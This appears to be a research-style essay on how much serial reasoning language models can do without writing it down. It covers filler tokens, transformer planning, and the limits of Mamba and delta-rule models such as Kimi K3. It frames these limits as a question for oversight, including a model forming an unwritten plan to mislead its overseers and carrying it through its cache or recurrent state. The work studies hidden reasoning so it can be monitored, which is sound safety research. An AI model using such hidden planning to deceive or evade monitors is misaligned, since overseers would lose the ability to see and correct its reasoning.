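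The interventions make this convincing. Changing the "rabbit" feature changed the whole line, including the words that led up to the ending, so the feature was not merely a by-product of reading about carrots. The model had selected an ending several words before writing it and used it to shape the words in between, with no recurrent state. This is the laptop example from above in a real model.

The plan was also very short. The model could find a word that rhymes with "grab it" and suits a hungry man in one forward pass, and then only had to read the result when producing later words. Nothing in the rhyming experiment suggests that the model repeatedly revised its choice as it wrote the line, and the number of layers would have limited how many times it could. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, describe the study as qualitative and propose much simpler measures of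 implicit planning, which they apply to rhyming and question answering.

### What meaningless tokens can do

Filler tokens are dots, counting sequences or other irrelevant text placed between a question and its answer. They offer a cleaner test of the difference between width and depth. If they are the same for every question, they add no information about the problem to the first layer's input, so any benefit must come from unwritten computation or from a side effect of a longer prompt.

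Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a four-layer transformer on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model receives a list of small tuples of digits and must determine whether any three add up to zero in every place, ignoring tens. With (0,5), (7,5), (2,2) and (1,3), the answer is yes, because the last three add up to (10,10). A list of 12 tuples contains 66 pairs and 220 triples. Dots let the model divide up the work. Each dot can add up one pair in one layer, then search the list in the next layer for a third tuple that completes the sum. The final token then only has to check whether any dot found one. A list with more pairs requires more dots but no additional layers.

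With dots, the model solved every problem of length 12. Without them it scored 66%, close to guessing, even though Pfau and colleagues gave it five times as many passes over the training data. The model learned to use the dots only when its training data also included written solutions that listed the sums of the pairs, which the dots can compute in parallel. Training on written solutions whose later steps depended on earlier results produced almost no benefit from dots.

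Pfau and colleagues explain that a transformer with filler tokens remains within the complexity class TC⁰, just like a single forward pass, as long as the number of filler tokens is polynomial in the length of the problem. Filler may let the transformer solve more of the problems in that class, whereas a long enough written chain of thought can let it solve problems outside the class.

In 2024, commercial models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from filler. Many newer models do. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested thirteen models on arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations and on the multiplication of four-digit numbers. The models had to answer at once, either directly or after counting from 1 to 100. Six of them show the range of results (percentage correct):

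| Model | Arithmetic, direct | Arithmetic, with filler | Multiplication, direct | Multiplication, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |

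Claude Opus 4.6 made the largest gain, from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic. But researchers can't insert the filler themselves through its API or GPT-5.5's, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that selection effects may have influenced both models' results.

Filler also helped Opus 4.5 with a hidden task. Baherwani and colleagues instructed it to answer "N/A" whenever the product of two numbers was odd, so it had to check a property of an answer it hadn't yet given. It answered "N/A" in 33.5% of the relevant cases without filler and 44.5% with it, and its multiplication was as accurate as before. This check is simple, since a product is odd exactly when both numbers are. Filler brought no significant gain on two harder conditions, based on remainders after division by 3 and by 7.

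Some of the benefit of filler tokens may not come from reasoning about the question. In one experiment on the open model Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler tokens from attending to anything before them. Filler still improved multiplication, even though those tokens had no access to the numbers being multiplied. Filler may sometimes help just by shifting positions or redistributing attention, so a gain in accuracy alone is weak evidence of hidden calculation.

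### Looking inside the dots

Brauer and colleagues provide the missing evidence by examining what two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, compute at the filler tokens. One of their tasks gives the model a small system of equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asks for 3da − 79. The model must compute 102, 81 and 243 without writing them down, then answer 164. Adding filler tokens raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%.

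Brauer and colleagues tested whether the models relied on the dots by transplanting parts of the cache. They ran a model on one question, the donor, and copied only the cache entries for the dots into a run on a matching question with a different answer. One test asked models to add a number to a remembered fact, such as the age at which Mozart died. There, the donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. With the equations, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th place, and the model gave it in 6% of cases. More often, the transplant only spoiled the original answer. But a general disturbance wouldn't have favoured the donor's answer, so the cache entries for the dots must have held information specific to the question.

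The model also used the extra tokens as working space, with different dots holding different intermediate results. When the task was to add two remembered facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number tended to appear in the early dots and the second in later ones. Transplanting just the 12 positions where the first number was often visible produced 93% of the effect of transplanting all the dots, while transplanting the other 41 had little effect.

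In the equations task, Brauer and colleagues looked for the intermediate values with the logit lens, a method that converts a vector from a middle layer into word probabilities as if it were the final output. Without filler, the values all appeared at the final token, the early ones in lower layers and the answer near the top. With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same order by layer but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. With filler, the calculation still seems to pass through the layers only once, as the architecture would lead one to expect. Brauer and colleagues caution that this comparison is a visual summary of a single task and doesn't prove that filler and written reasoning use different algorithms.

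Filler can double a model's accuracy on a four-step calculation even though it adds no depth. A stack of 60 layers probably has enough depth for four small operations already. The difficulty may be retrieving, holding and combining several values within a single vector, and extra positions would make that easier. If so, the benefit should stop growing at some point. Accuracy on the task of adding a number to one fact did level off, at around 72% with 100 to 500 filler tokens, and very long filler made performance worse.

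### Questions that need one fact to find another

Questions with several hops show more directly how the upward-only rule limits a model. To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a model has to identify the singer before it can look up his mother. Biran and colleagues (2024), as summarized by Brauer and colleagues, found that models tend to identify the linking person in early layers and look up the second fact in later ones. When the researchers copied vectors from later layers back into earlier ones and ran the model on from there, they corrected up to 66% of previously wrong answers. Many of the failures thus seem to have occurred because the model found the first fact in too late a layer, with too few suitable layers left to look up the second. Copying the vector back made the first fact available to earlier layers, which an ordinary transformer can do only by writing the name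 down.

Models can also know two facts and still be unable to combine them without writing out the reasoning. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports experiments in which researchers taught invented facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, so the models couldn't have seen the combined answers in their training data. The models failed to connect two invented facts but could succeed when one of the facts was real. Models can therefore do this kind of reasoning in some cases, but success on familiar facts may overstate how well they do it.

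Stronger models and filler both raise the limit. Brauer and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. The model still got about two-thirds of the questions wrong, although they would take only a few short lines to work out in writing.

### How long a task can a model do in its head?

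Counting hops works only for multi-hop questions. A more general measure of a task is the time a person would need to do it. Redwood Research used this measure to estimate the length of competition mathematics problems that models solve half the time without a chain of thought. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, the length was 3.5 minutes, and the length models could handle had been doubling every nine months. If the trend has held, it would be seven or eight minutes for the best models in autumn 2026.

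The human times are shaky because Redwood Research had no measurements of people. It asked Opus 4.5 itself to estimate how long a typical participant in the AIME, an American school math competition, would take on each problem. Repeating the problem in the prompt also improved performance substantially. Like filler, repetition gives a model more tokens to compute with but no extra layers, so the measured length depends partly on how the tester writes the prompt.

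Because the models answered immediately, the trend has to come from deeper models or from better use of the depth they have, not from longer chains of hidden steps spread over the text. *Think Fast* (Gould and colleagues, 2026), which also concerns the length of task that models complete without a chain of thought, estimates that having about 1.3 times as many layers doubles that length. Gould and colleagues have doubts about this figure, and the effect of depth is hard to isolate because developers who add layers usually also add parameters and improve the training.

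If the estimate is roughly right, doubling the number of layers would multiply the length of task by about six. Redwood Research projects that depth will grow about 1.22-fold a year. At that rate, models would take about sixteen months to become 1.3 times as deep, which would double the length of task. The doubling time observed in mathematics is nine months, so the rest of the growth would have to come from something other than depth. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different tests and the growth in depth is a projection.

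A few minutes of unwritten work is enough for some things an overseer would care about, such as deciding to give a misleading answer. In a transformer, that decision can then stay in the cache for the rest of the conversation. The reply to the worry about recurrence is therefore right that ordinary transformers can also plan without writing the plan down. But it doesn't show that their unwritten reasoning can get longer as the text does. A plan formed at layer 20 of 60 can be developed through only 40 more layers, whether the model writes ten more tokens or ten thousand. This limit depends on each layer reading only its own past cache entries. It would not hold in a design with cache sharing across loops, where early loops of a new token can read what later loops stored, or in a model that feeds a nonlinear state back into itself at every token.

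## Mamba: a recurrent state that reasons less than expected

Mamba is a language-model design that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023. It is a type of state-space model with a linear recurrence, and it replaces attention with a recurrent state of fixed size, so its memory use doesn't grow with the text. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li et al., 2026) cites several large hybrid models that combine such layers with attention. Mamba is barely more able than a transformer to reason at length without writing anything down, even though its state passes from token to token within a layer and so seems to let reasoning continue for as long as the text lasts.

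### A hidden calculation beside a visible one

One researcher tested the idea by training two tiny four-layer models, a transformer and a Mamba, to do two calculations at once. The input is a series of words such as "two", "double", "two". The visible task is to write down a running total of the letters in the words, modulo 5 (the remainder after division by 5). The hidden task treats the same words as instructions, with "two" meaning add 2 and "double" meaning multiply by 2, also modulo 5. The model may write the hidden value only at the end.

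If both values start at 0, the example runs:

| Word | Visible total (written) | Hidden value (unwritten) |
|---|---|---|
| two | 3 | 2 |
| double | 3 + 6 = 9, so 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| two | 4 + 3 = 7, so 2 | 4 + 2 = 6, so 1 |

The model writes 3, 4 and 2 along the way and then has to produce the 1, but nothing it has written reveals the hidden value.

Training began with single instructions and moved to longer series as the model mastered each length. The researcher expected Mamba to get further than the transformer because of its recurrence, but the transformer got further.

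The explanation was that Mamba's recurrence updates each of the many numbers in its state, called channels, separately. Suppose five channels stand for the hidden values 0 to 4, and only the channel for the current value is on. The word "double" then has to turn on the channel for 4 if the current value is 2, but leave it off if the value is 1. But the update to the channel for 4 depends only on the incoming token and what that channel already held, not on whether the channel for 2 was on.

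To check this explanation, the researcher changed only the recurrent part of Mamba so that the channels could mix. The modified model solved the hidden task. Removing the nonlinear function that followed the mixing helped slightly.

A further test used transformers with one to five layers. In theory, each extra layer should allow at least one more hidden instruction, but in practice it took about three extra layers to gain one. The researcher trained on about a million examples and thought that longer training would narrow the gap. The ratio is weak evidence about large models because the test used small models and a single artificial task, but it fits the general finding that models use much less serial depth than they have.

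The experiment doesn't rule out hidden reasoning in Mamba. Mamba's channels can't interact inside the recurrence, but they mix freely between layers, so the model can still take hidden steps from one layer to the next, as a transformer does.

### Eight updates in three rounds

For a single channel, Mamba's update is

hₜ = aₜ·hₜ₋₁ + bₜ

The multiplier aₜ sets how much of the old value the channel keeps, and bₜ is what the current token adds. Both depend on the token but not on the state. Lahoti and colleagues write the multiplier as e^(ΔA), where A is negative and Δ is a positive number that the layer computes from the token, so the multiplier lies between 0 and 1. A large Δ makes the old value decay faster and gives the current token more weight, while a small Δ leaves the state almost unchanged.

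Putting one update inside the next gives

h₂ = a₂·(a₁·h₀ + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂·a₁)·h₀ + (a₂·b₁ + b₂)

Two successive updates combine into a single update with multiplier a₂·a₁ and added amount a₂·b₁ + b₂. A computer can work out both numbers without knowing the starting state h₀, so it can merge later updates while it is still merging earlier ones.

Take eight updates, each written as a multiplier and an added amount:

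(0.5, 0), (1, 2), (0.5, 1), (0.5, 4), (1, 2), (0.5, 0), (0.5, 4), (1, 1)

From a starting state of 8, running them one after another gives 4, 6, 4, 6, 8, 4, 6 and finally 7. Merging neighbours reaches the same result in three rounds:

- Round 1 merges eight updates into four: (0.5, 2), (0.25, 4.5), (0.5, 1), (0.5, 5)
- Round 2 merges four into two: (0.125, 5), (0.25, 5.5)
- Round 3 merges two into one: (0.03125, 6.75)

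In round 1, for instance, "halve and add 1" followed by "halve and add 4" becomes "quarter and add 4.5". Applying the last pair to the starting state of 8 gives 0.03125 × 8 + 6.75 = 7.

This method is called a parallel scan, and with some extra bookkeeping it also computes all the intermediate states. Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026) give its depth as proportional to the logarithm of the text's length in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, so doubling the text adds only one round. The number of rounds an attention layer needs to add up its weighted values grows in the same way, which fits Redwood Research's rating of Mamba as only moderately deeper than a transformer.

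The scan is also a realistic circuit, because developers train Mamba models with similar parallel methods. Mamba generates text one token at a time, but training that way would leave most of a modern chip idle.

This shortcut generally doesn't work for a nonlinear recurrence, such as the one in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, because nested nonlinear functions usually have no shorter form.

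### Shuffled cups and two complexity classes

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives the clearest theoretical account of Mamba's limits. It asks whether state-space models are better than transformers at state tracking, which means following how a situation changes through a series of updates. Its answer uses two complexity classes, TC⁰ and NC¹. TC⁰ is the constant-depth class that also limits a transformer's single forward pass, and its circuits may use gates with any number of inputs. NC¹ contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates can solve at a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Everything in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, because a shallow tree of two-input gates can replace each large gate. Complexity theorists widely believe that NC¹ also contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

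Merrill and colleagues show that Mamba fits into the smaller class, although the parallel scan might seem to need the larger one. If the state starts at zero, a channel's final value is the sum of every token's bₜ, each multiplied by all the later multipliers. Circuits with large gates can multiply or add up a long list of numbers in constant depth. A Mamba with a fixed number of layers does this a fixed number of times, so the whole model needs only constant depth.

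The proof holds as long as the numbers' precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* reaches the same conclusion for much higher precision.

Merrill and colleagues contrast this with the problem of composing permutations of five items. For example, five balls lie under five cups, a text describes a series of swaps, and the task is to work out where a certain ball ends up. David Barrington proved in 1989 that this is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, meaning that a constant-depth solution to it would yield one for every other problem in the class. So if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no Mamba model with a fixed number of layers can track the ball through swap series of every length. The same goes for following a chess game from the start and end squares of each move, or running a program that keeps swapping its variables.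 Transformers have the same limit.

Merrill and colleagues call such problems "inherently sequential", which may overstate how deep they are. Two permutations in a row are equivalent to one permutation, so a computer can combine a thousand of them in ten rounds by merging them in pairs, as it can with Mamba's updates. The depth that the theorem shows Mamba lacks is therefore fairly modest. Even if a model could follow the cups, that would not show that it could take a thousand hidden steps that can't be merged.

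### Layers against length

Merrill and colleagues also trained models on three problems, each with 60 possible states. The hard case used the 60 rearrangements of five items that an even number of swaps can produce. Another was addition modulo 60, where the order of the updates doesn't matter. In the third, order matters but constant-depth circuits can still solve the problem. The models received a series of updates and had to give the current state after each one, without reading their own earlier answers.

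The researchers then measured how many layers each model needed to get more than 90% of whole sequences right. A conventional recurrent network needed one layer on all three problems, at every length tested. On the two problems where order matters, Mamba and the transformer needed more layers as the sequences grew longer. The tests covered sequences of up to about 20 updates and models of up to four layers.

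Mamba never needed more layers than the transformer on those two problems, and it often needed fewer. This reverses the ranking in the toy experiment. The training signal may explain the difference, since Merrill and colleagues supplied the right answer at every position, while the toy models learned only from the final value and had to do a second task at the same time. Neither experiment isolates the cause, so the toy ranking shouldn't be taken as evidence that Mamba is the safer design.

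A fourth model in these experiments, a state-space model, tests the toy experiment's explanation more directly. Each token determines a full matrix that mixes the channels, and the recurrence has no nonlinearity. The model solved all three problems with one layer. The proof for Mamba doesn't apply to it, because constant-depth circuits can't multiply long series of general matrices unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same. The updates can still be combined in pairs, so the depth of the computation grows far more slowly than the length of the text.

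Merging updates takes far more computation when they mix channels. With 128 channels, merging the multipliers of two ordinary Mamba updates takes 128 multiplications, while merging two full 128-by-128 matrices by the standard method takes 128³, or about two million. The researcher behind the toy experiment, who would like such recurrences banned before they become competitive, found this somewhat reassuring but warned that new hardware could make the extra computation less of an obstacle.

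### Why the toy task is easier than it looks

The theorem about permutations doesn't rule out solving the toy task. Each hidden instruction multiplies the current value by one number, adds another, and takes the remainder modulo 5. If no instruction multiplies by zero, there are 4 × 5 = 20 possible operations. Their order matters. Starting from 3, doubling and then adding 2 gives 3, while adding 2 and then doubling gives 0.

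These operations form a solvable group, which roughly means that the group can be broken into parts within which order doesn't matter. Here the parts are the multiplications and the additions. Constant-depth circuits can handle any solvable group. The permutations of five items are hard because they can't be broken up this way.

The hidden instructions also have the same form as Mamba's own update, except that they work modulo 5. The rule above can merge them, so eight instructions take three rounds. A model that had learned to merge them would not need long serial reasoning even for a very long series. The toy experiment is therefore better described as a test of state tracking.

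This also explains why removing the nonlinearity did no harm. With one channel for each of the five values, every instruction just moves the "on" signal from one channel to another, which linear mixing can do with a matrix of zeros and ones. The toy task contains no steps that are hard to merge, so this result doesn't show that nonlinearity adds nothing to hidden reasoning in general.

A different theorem does bear on the toy task. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, proved that at finite precision, no state-space model whose multipliers are never negative can tell, for texts of every length, whether the number of ones in a string is even. In a long run of ones, every token applies the same update. With a multiplier of 0.5 and an added amount of 1, the state goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2, while the right answer keeps alternating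 between odd and even. A multiplier of exactly 1 would let the channel count upwards, but the layer then rescales its output, and large counts become almost indistinguishable. With a multiplier of −1, a channel that starts at 1 would flip between −1 and 1.

The same obstacle applies to counting modulo 5, which is what the toy task becomes if every instruction is "one". So no Mamba could do the task at every length. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) confirms this result for floating-point numbers but constructs a counterexample with unsigned integers. Language models normally compute their states in floating point, so the exception makes little practical difference.

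However, the theorem concerns sequences of unlimited length, and the toy problems were as short as a single instruction. Merrill and colleagues report that Mamba needed additional layers only where order matters. It therefore apparently needed none for addition modulo 60 over sequences of up to about 20, although the same theorem rules out that task at unlimited length. The toy Mamba's failure on short series thus reflects what a small model learned in training more than what the architecture can represent.

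### Good at keeping, poor at changing

Sarrof and colleagues also found that Mamba does better than a transformer on the flip-flop task, in which the text contains instructions to write a bit, ignore a bit, or read back the last bit written. A state-space model with two layers can do this at any length. It sets the multiplier to 0 when told to write a bit, which erases the old one, and to 1 otherwise, which preserves it. Transformers can solve the task in principle, but in practice they often fail on texts unlike those they trained on.

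Sarrof and colleagues proved that models of Mamba's type can follow any process with a finite number of states, provided it involves no counting modulo a number. That covers much of what a hidden plan might need. For example, a Mamba model could store an intention, keep it unchanged through thousands of tokens and replace it when a certain signal appears.

For an overseer, that poses much the same problem as the plan in a transformer's cache. But Mamba's recurrence doesn't let the model keep elaborating the plan for as long as the text continues. Each time a later version of the plan depends on a combination of several stored values, the model has to combine them in a higher layer, and it will eventually run out of layers.

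### Do later versions remove the restriction?

Mamba-2, from 2024, simplified the recurrence further by using one multiplier for a whole block of channels rather than one for each channel, which makes training faster. A variant that Shakerinava and colleagues call negative Mamba instead replaces each multiplier a with 2a − 1, which extends the range down to almost −1. The model can then tell odd from even, but it cannot count modulo larger numbers.

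Mamba-3, published in March 2026 by Lahoti and colleagues, including Gu and Dao, goes further. It groups the channels into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and lets each token rotate that point around the centre as well as pull it closer to the centre. Rotation suits modular counting. To track whether the number of ones is odd or even, the layer turns the point 180 degrees for each one. To add modulo 5, it turns the point 72 degrees for each unit, so five units bring it back to where it started.

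Lahoti and colleagues trained models on short sequences from three tasks and tested them on longer ones. The scores are percentages, scaled so that guessing earns about zero:

| Model | Odd or even | Modular arithmetic | Modular arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 0.90 | 47.81 | 0.88 |
| Mamba-3 without rotation | 2.27 | 1.49 | 0.72 |
| Mamba-3 | 100.00 | 98.51 | 87.75 |

The paper describes Mamba-2 as no better than guessing on these tasks, which doesn't fit its score of 47.81 on the middle one. The two versions of Mamba-3 make a cleaner comparison because they differ only in the rotation, which has an unmistakable effect.

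Rotation alone doesn't handle doubling. Doubling moves a value of 1 by one unit and a value of 2 by two, so the angle would have to depend on the current state. Two layers can get around this:

- The lower layer keeps track of how much doubling has happened so far. Modulo 5, four doublings cancel out (1, 2, 4, 3, 1), so a turn of 90 degrees for each is enough.
- The upper layer adds up the other instructions, after dividing each by the doubling so far.

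In "two, double, two", the first "two" counts as 2. The second comes after one doubling, so it counts as 1. The total is 3, and multiplying it by the accumulated factor of 2 gives 6, or 1 modulo 5, which is correct. The method works for series of any length.

Shakerinava and colleagues generalized this kind of construction into a theorem about models whose channels can rotate but not otherwise mix. With k layers, such a model can track exactly those groups that can be broken down into k parts within which order doesn't matter. The toy task needs two layers. No number of layers is enough to track the permutations of five items. The proof assumes finite precision but nothing about TC⁰ and NC¹.

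Training doesn't always find a solution that a model can represent. Shakerinava and colleagues trained multi-layer models on problems where order matters, such as the permutations of three items, and the models often failed to learn them even though, by the theorem, a solution exists. Training may likewise have missed a solution that the toy Mamba could represent for its short series.

Mamba-3 lets the state track more, though Lahoti and colleagues place the gain within TC⁰. It hardly changes the number of dependent steps, because two successive rotations combine into one, so the updates can still be merged in pairs. The evidence comes from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and nobody has shown what the richer state would do in a leading model.

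Lahoti and colleagues expect developers to use recurrent layers mainly in hybrids, because a fixed state is worse than attention at retrieving details from earlier in the text. A hybrid could keep unwritten information in both a KV cache and a recurrent state, but a long chain of dependent steps would still have to pass through its layers or through the text. The mixing that made the toy model succeed now takes much less compute. Delta-rule models such as Kimi K3 let the entries of the state interact through a restricted kind of matrix, which takes little enough compute for very large models.

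## Kimi K3 and other delta-rule models: a recurrent state that can track changes

A delta-rule layer uses its recurrent state as a lookup table. At each token, it reads the value stored under a key, removes some or all of it, and writes a new value. A key can span several entries of the state, so a single update can move a number from one entry to another, which Mamba's separate channels can't do. With the right settings, a delta-rule layer can track a ball under shuffled cups for thousands of swaps without writing down any intermediate steps. Kimi K3, a very large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 69 such layers. How much this ability should worry an overseer depends on whether released models use those settings and whether following a long series of updates amounts to reasoning.

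### Read, remove, write

The state is a matrix S, and multiplying S by a key reads out the value stored under that key. From the current token's vector, the layer computes a key k (a list of numbers scaled to length 1), a value v, and a number b that sets how strongly to write. The update is

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(I − b·kkᵀ) + b·vkᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged, and kkᵀ picks out the part of the state lying along k. After the update, the value stored under k is (1 − b) times the old value plus b times v. With b = 1, v replaces the old value. With b = 0.5, the layer stores the average of v and the old value, and with b = 0, the state does not change. Values stored under keys at right angles to k stay the same for any b.

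Now give the state one entry for each of two cups, with a 1 for the cup that hides the ball. A ball under the left cup is (1, 0). To swap the cups, the layer uses the key k = (1, −1)/√2 and writes no new value (v = 0). Working out I − b·kkᵀ shows that each entry then keeps a share 1 − b/2 of itself and receives a share b/2 of the other. Three swaps in a row give:

| b | After one swap | After two swaps | After three swaps |
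|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 0.5 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.625, 0.375) | (0.5625, 0.4375) |

With b = 2, the ball changes sides every time. With b = 1, the first swap averages the two entries, and no later step can recover where the ball was. With b below 1, the left entry stays larger, so the ball never seems to move.

The same method works with more cups. A key with 1/√2 at one cup, −1/√2 at another and zeros elsewhere swaps those two and leaves the others unchanged. If the ball starts under the first of three cups and the text describes swapping cups 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 3, the state goes from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), then to (0, 0, 1), and back to (1, 0, 0).

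In theory, this continues for any number of swaps, but a trained layer may miss the exact value of b. If b is 1.98, each swap shrinks the difference between the two entries by 2%, leaving 13% of it after a hundred swaps and about two billionths after a thousand. Linear recurrences are poor at correcting errors, so small disturbances can build up over a long text, according to recent work cited in *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026).

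### Which settings are enough

The update scales the state along k by a factor of 1 − b, which is an eigenvalue of the update's matrix. If b stays between 0 and 1, this eigenvalue is never negative. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proved that this rules out even the simplest tracking task, telling whether the number of ones in a text is odd or even. At finite precision, a linear recurrent model with any fixed number of layers can do this at every length only if at least one of its updates has a negative or complex eigenvalue. This extends Sarrof and colleagues' result on Mamba to models whose channels mix.

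Doubling b fixes this, because b then ranges from 0 to 2 and the eigenvalue can reach −1. Grazzi and colleagues widened the eigenvalue range in models with separate channels and trained them on sequences of up to 40 bits. With the wider range, accuracy on the odd-or-even task rose from chance to perfect on sequences of up to 256 bits. They also trained language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with the wider range. Training remained stable, the models predicted ordinary text about as well as before, and the delta-rule version predicted code and mathematics better.

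One delta-rule update can swap only two items, and a single token may call for more than that. Putting five items into an arbitrary new order can take four swaps. Researchers have proposed several ways around this. DeltaProduct makes several delta-rule updates per token instead of one. RWKV-7 lets each channel set its own strength of removal. Complex KDA, the proposal of Siems and colleagues, modifies the version of the delta rule that K3 uses. Siems and colleagues collect what each design provably can do if every token may stand for any rearrangement:

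| Design | Range of b | One layer can track | Layers that suffice for rearrangements of five or more items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet, original | 0 to 1 | Not even odd or even | None |
| Gated DeltaNet, extended | 0 to 2 | Odd or even | 4 |
| RWKV-7 | 0 to 2, separate for each channel | Odd or even | 4 |
| DeltaProduct, two updates per token | 0 to 2 | Rearrangements of four items | 3 |
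| Complex KDA | 0 to 2 | Rearrangements of four items | 3 |

DeltaProduct can also track n items in a single layer if it makes n − 1 updates per token, one for each swap that may be needed. If the text contains only single swaps, as in the cup example, one layer of plain DeltaNet is enough for any number of items.

The designs that need several layers spread the work over time. One part of the model counts tokens in a repeating cycle. Another part works out the combined rearrangement for a block of tokens and splits it into single swaps. The last layer applies one swap per token, a little behind the text, and a final step corrects for the delay. Complex KDA needs one layer fewer than DeltaNet because it can build the counter in one layer instead of two.

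It can do that because it can rotate its state. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the layer in K3, multiplies each channel of the state by its own forgetting rate before the delta-rule step, while the older Gated DeltaNet uses one rate for the whole state (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026). With b = 2, the delta-rule step is a reflection. A forgetting rate of −1 would flip its channel, which is a second reflection, and two reflections in different mirrors make a rotation. Siems and colleagues prove that this requires both b above 1 and a negative forgetting rate. Ordinary KDA doesn't allow negative rates.

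Their experiments agree with the theory. They trained one-layer models on series of up to 32 rearrangements and tested them on longer ones, scoring accuracy from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect. With both changes, the models did well on three items and fairly well on four, though accuracy on four declined at long lengths. With only one of the changes, the score on three items was about 0.2. A model that tracked only whether the number of swaps was odd or even would get the same score, because this would narrow the six possible orders to three, and a guess among three is right one time in three.

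A one-layer solution exists for the 60 even rearrangements of five items, the hard case that Mamba failed on, but ordinary training didn't find it. A smaller model did learn the task when the researchers started its training close to the known solution. So the proofs give an upper limit on what a layer could do, and a trained model may fall well below it.

### The settings in released models

Most of the best-known releases keep b in its original range. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model in which three of every four layers are Gated DeltaNet layers with b up to 2. They point out that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5 and Moonshot's Kimi Linear don't use this extended range. By the theorem of Grazzi and colleagues, the recurrent layers of those three models can't track without error whether a count is odd or even over a text of arbitrary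 length, let alone follow the cups.

K3 probably belongs with them. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka describes it as essentially Kimi Linear scaled up from 48 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion. Kimi (2026) doesn't mention the range of b in its announcement. Siems and colleagues say they had the idea to extend KDA after reading Moonshot's report on K3, which also suggests that K3 lacks the extension.

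The restriction is only weakly reassuring because it is easy to remove. Siems and colleagues did so with a minor change to existing KDA code, and their version ran at 96–97% of the original speed. In language models of 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on common-sense questions was 54.06% with the extension and 54.09% without. During ordinary training on web text, the model began to use negative forgetting rates and values of b above 1, and their combination produced rotations mainly in the first two layers. Nobody yet knows what those rotations do. A developer could therefore give a model of K3's size this ability with little effort or loss of performance, and might do so just because it helps a little with code.

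### A million updates in twenty rounds

K3 accepts texts of up to a million tokens, so a delta-rule layer can make a million updates, each acting on the result of the one before. A shallow circuit can compute all of these updates, so they do not amount to a million hidden steps of reasoning.

The matrix for each update depends on the current token's input to the layer, not on the state, so Mamba's parallel scan also works here and merges a million updates in twenty rounds.

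Each round takes more sequential steps in K3 than in Mamba. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* gives the state of each attention head in K3 as a 128 × 128 matrix. Each entry in the product of two such matrices is a sum of 128 products, so computing it takes one step to multiply and seven to add the results in pairs. Adding the newly written information takes one more step. With nine steps per round, the 20 rounds in a layer take 180 steps. The scan in a Mamba layer needs about 20 × 2 = 40, and the corresponding sums in an attention layer need about 27. These are rough upper bounds, and a better circuit might need fewer steps.

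The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the text's length, and the steps in each round grow with the logarithm of the state's width, so Redwood Research considers the extra depth worse than Mamba's "but not much worse". *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) proves more generally that logarithmic-depth circuits with arithmetic gates can simulate every linear recurrent model, whatever matrices it uses. Delta-rule models can solve the hardest tracking problems in NC¹, which Mamba can't do unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same, but this only increases their depth from constant to roughly logarithmic.

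Tracking differs from reasoning in where the next step comes from. In the cup game, the text supplies every swap in advance. The combined effect of swaps 251 to 500 doesn't depend on where the ball was after swap 250, so a computer can work it out separately. Someone planning a break-in can't split the work like that, because what to try at step 251 depends on what failed at step 250.

One could split even this kind of work by preparing the second half for every possible outcome of the first. With three cups, there are only three outcomes. A layer with 128 entries could represent 128 situations with one entry each. But a plan whose state takes 100 bits to describe has 2¹⁰⁰ possible situations, far too many to list. Long reasoning is serial when its intermediate results can take so many forms that the only practical method is to work through them in order.

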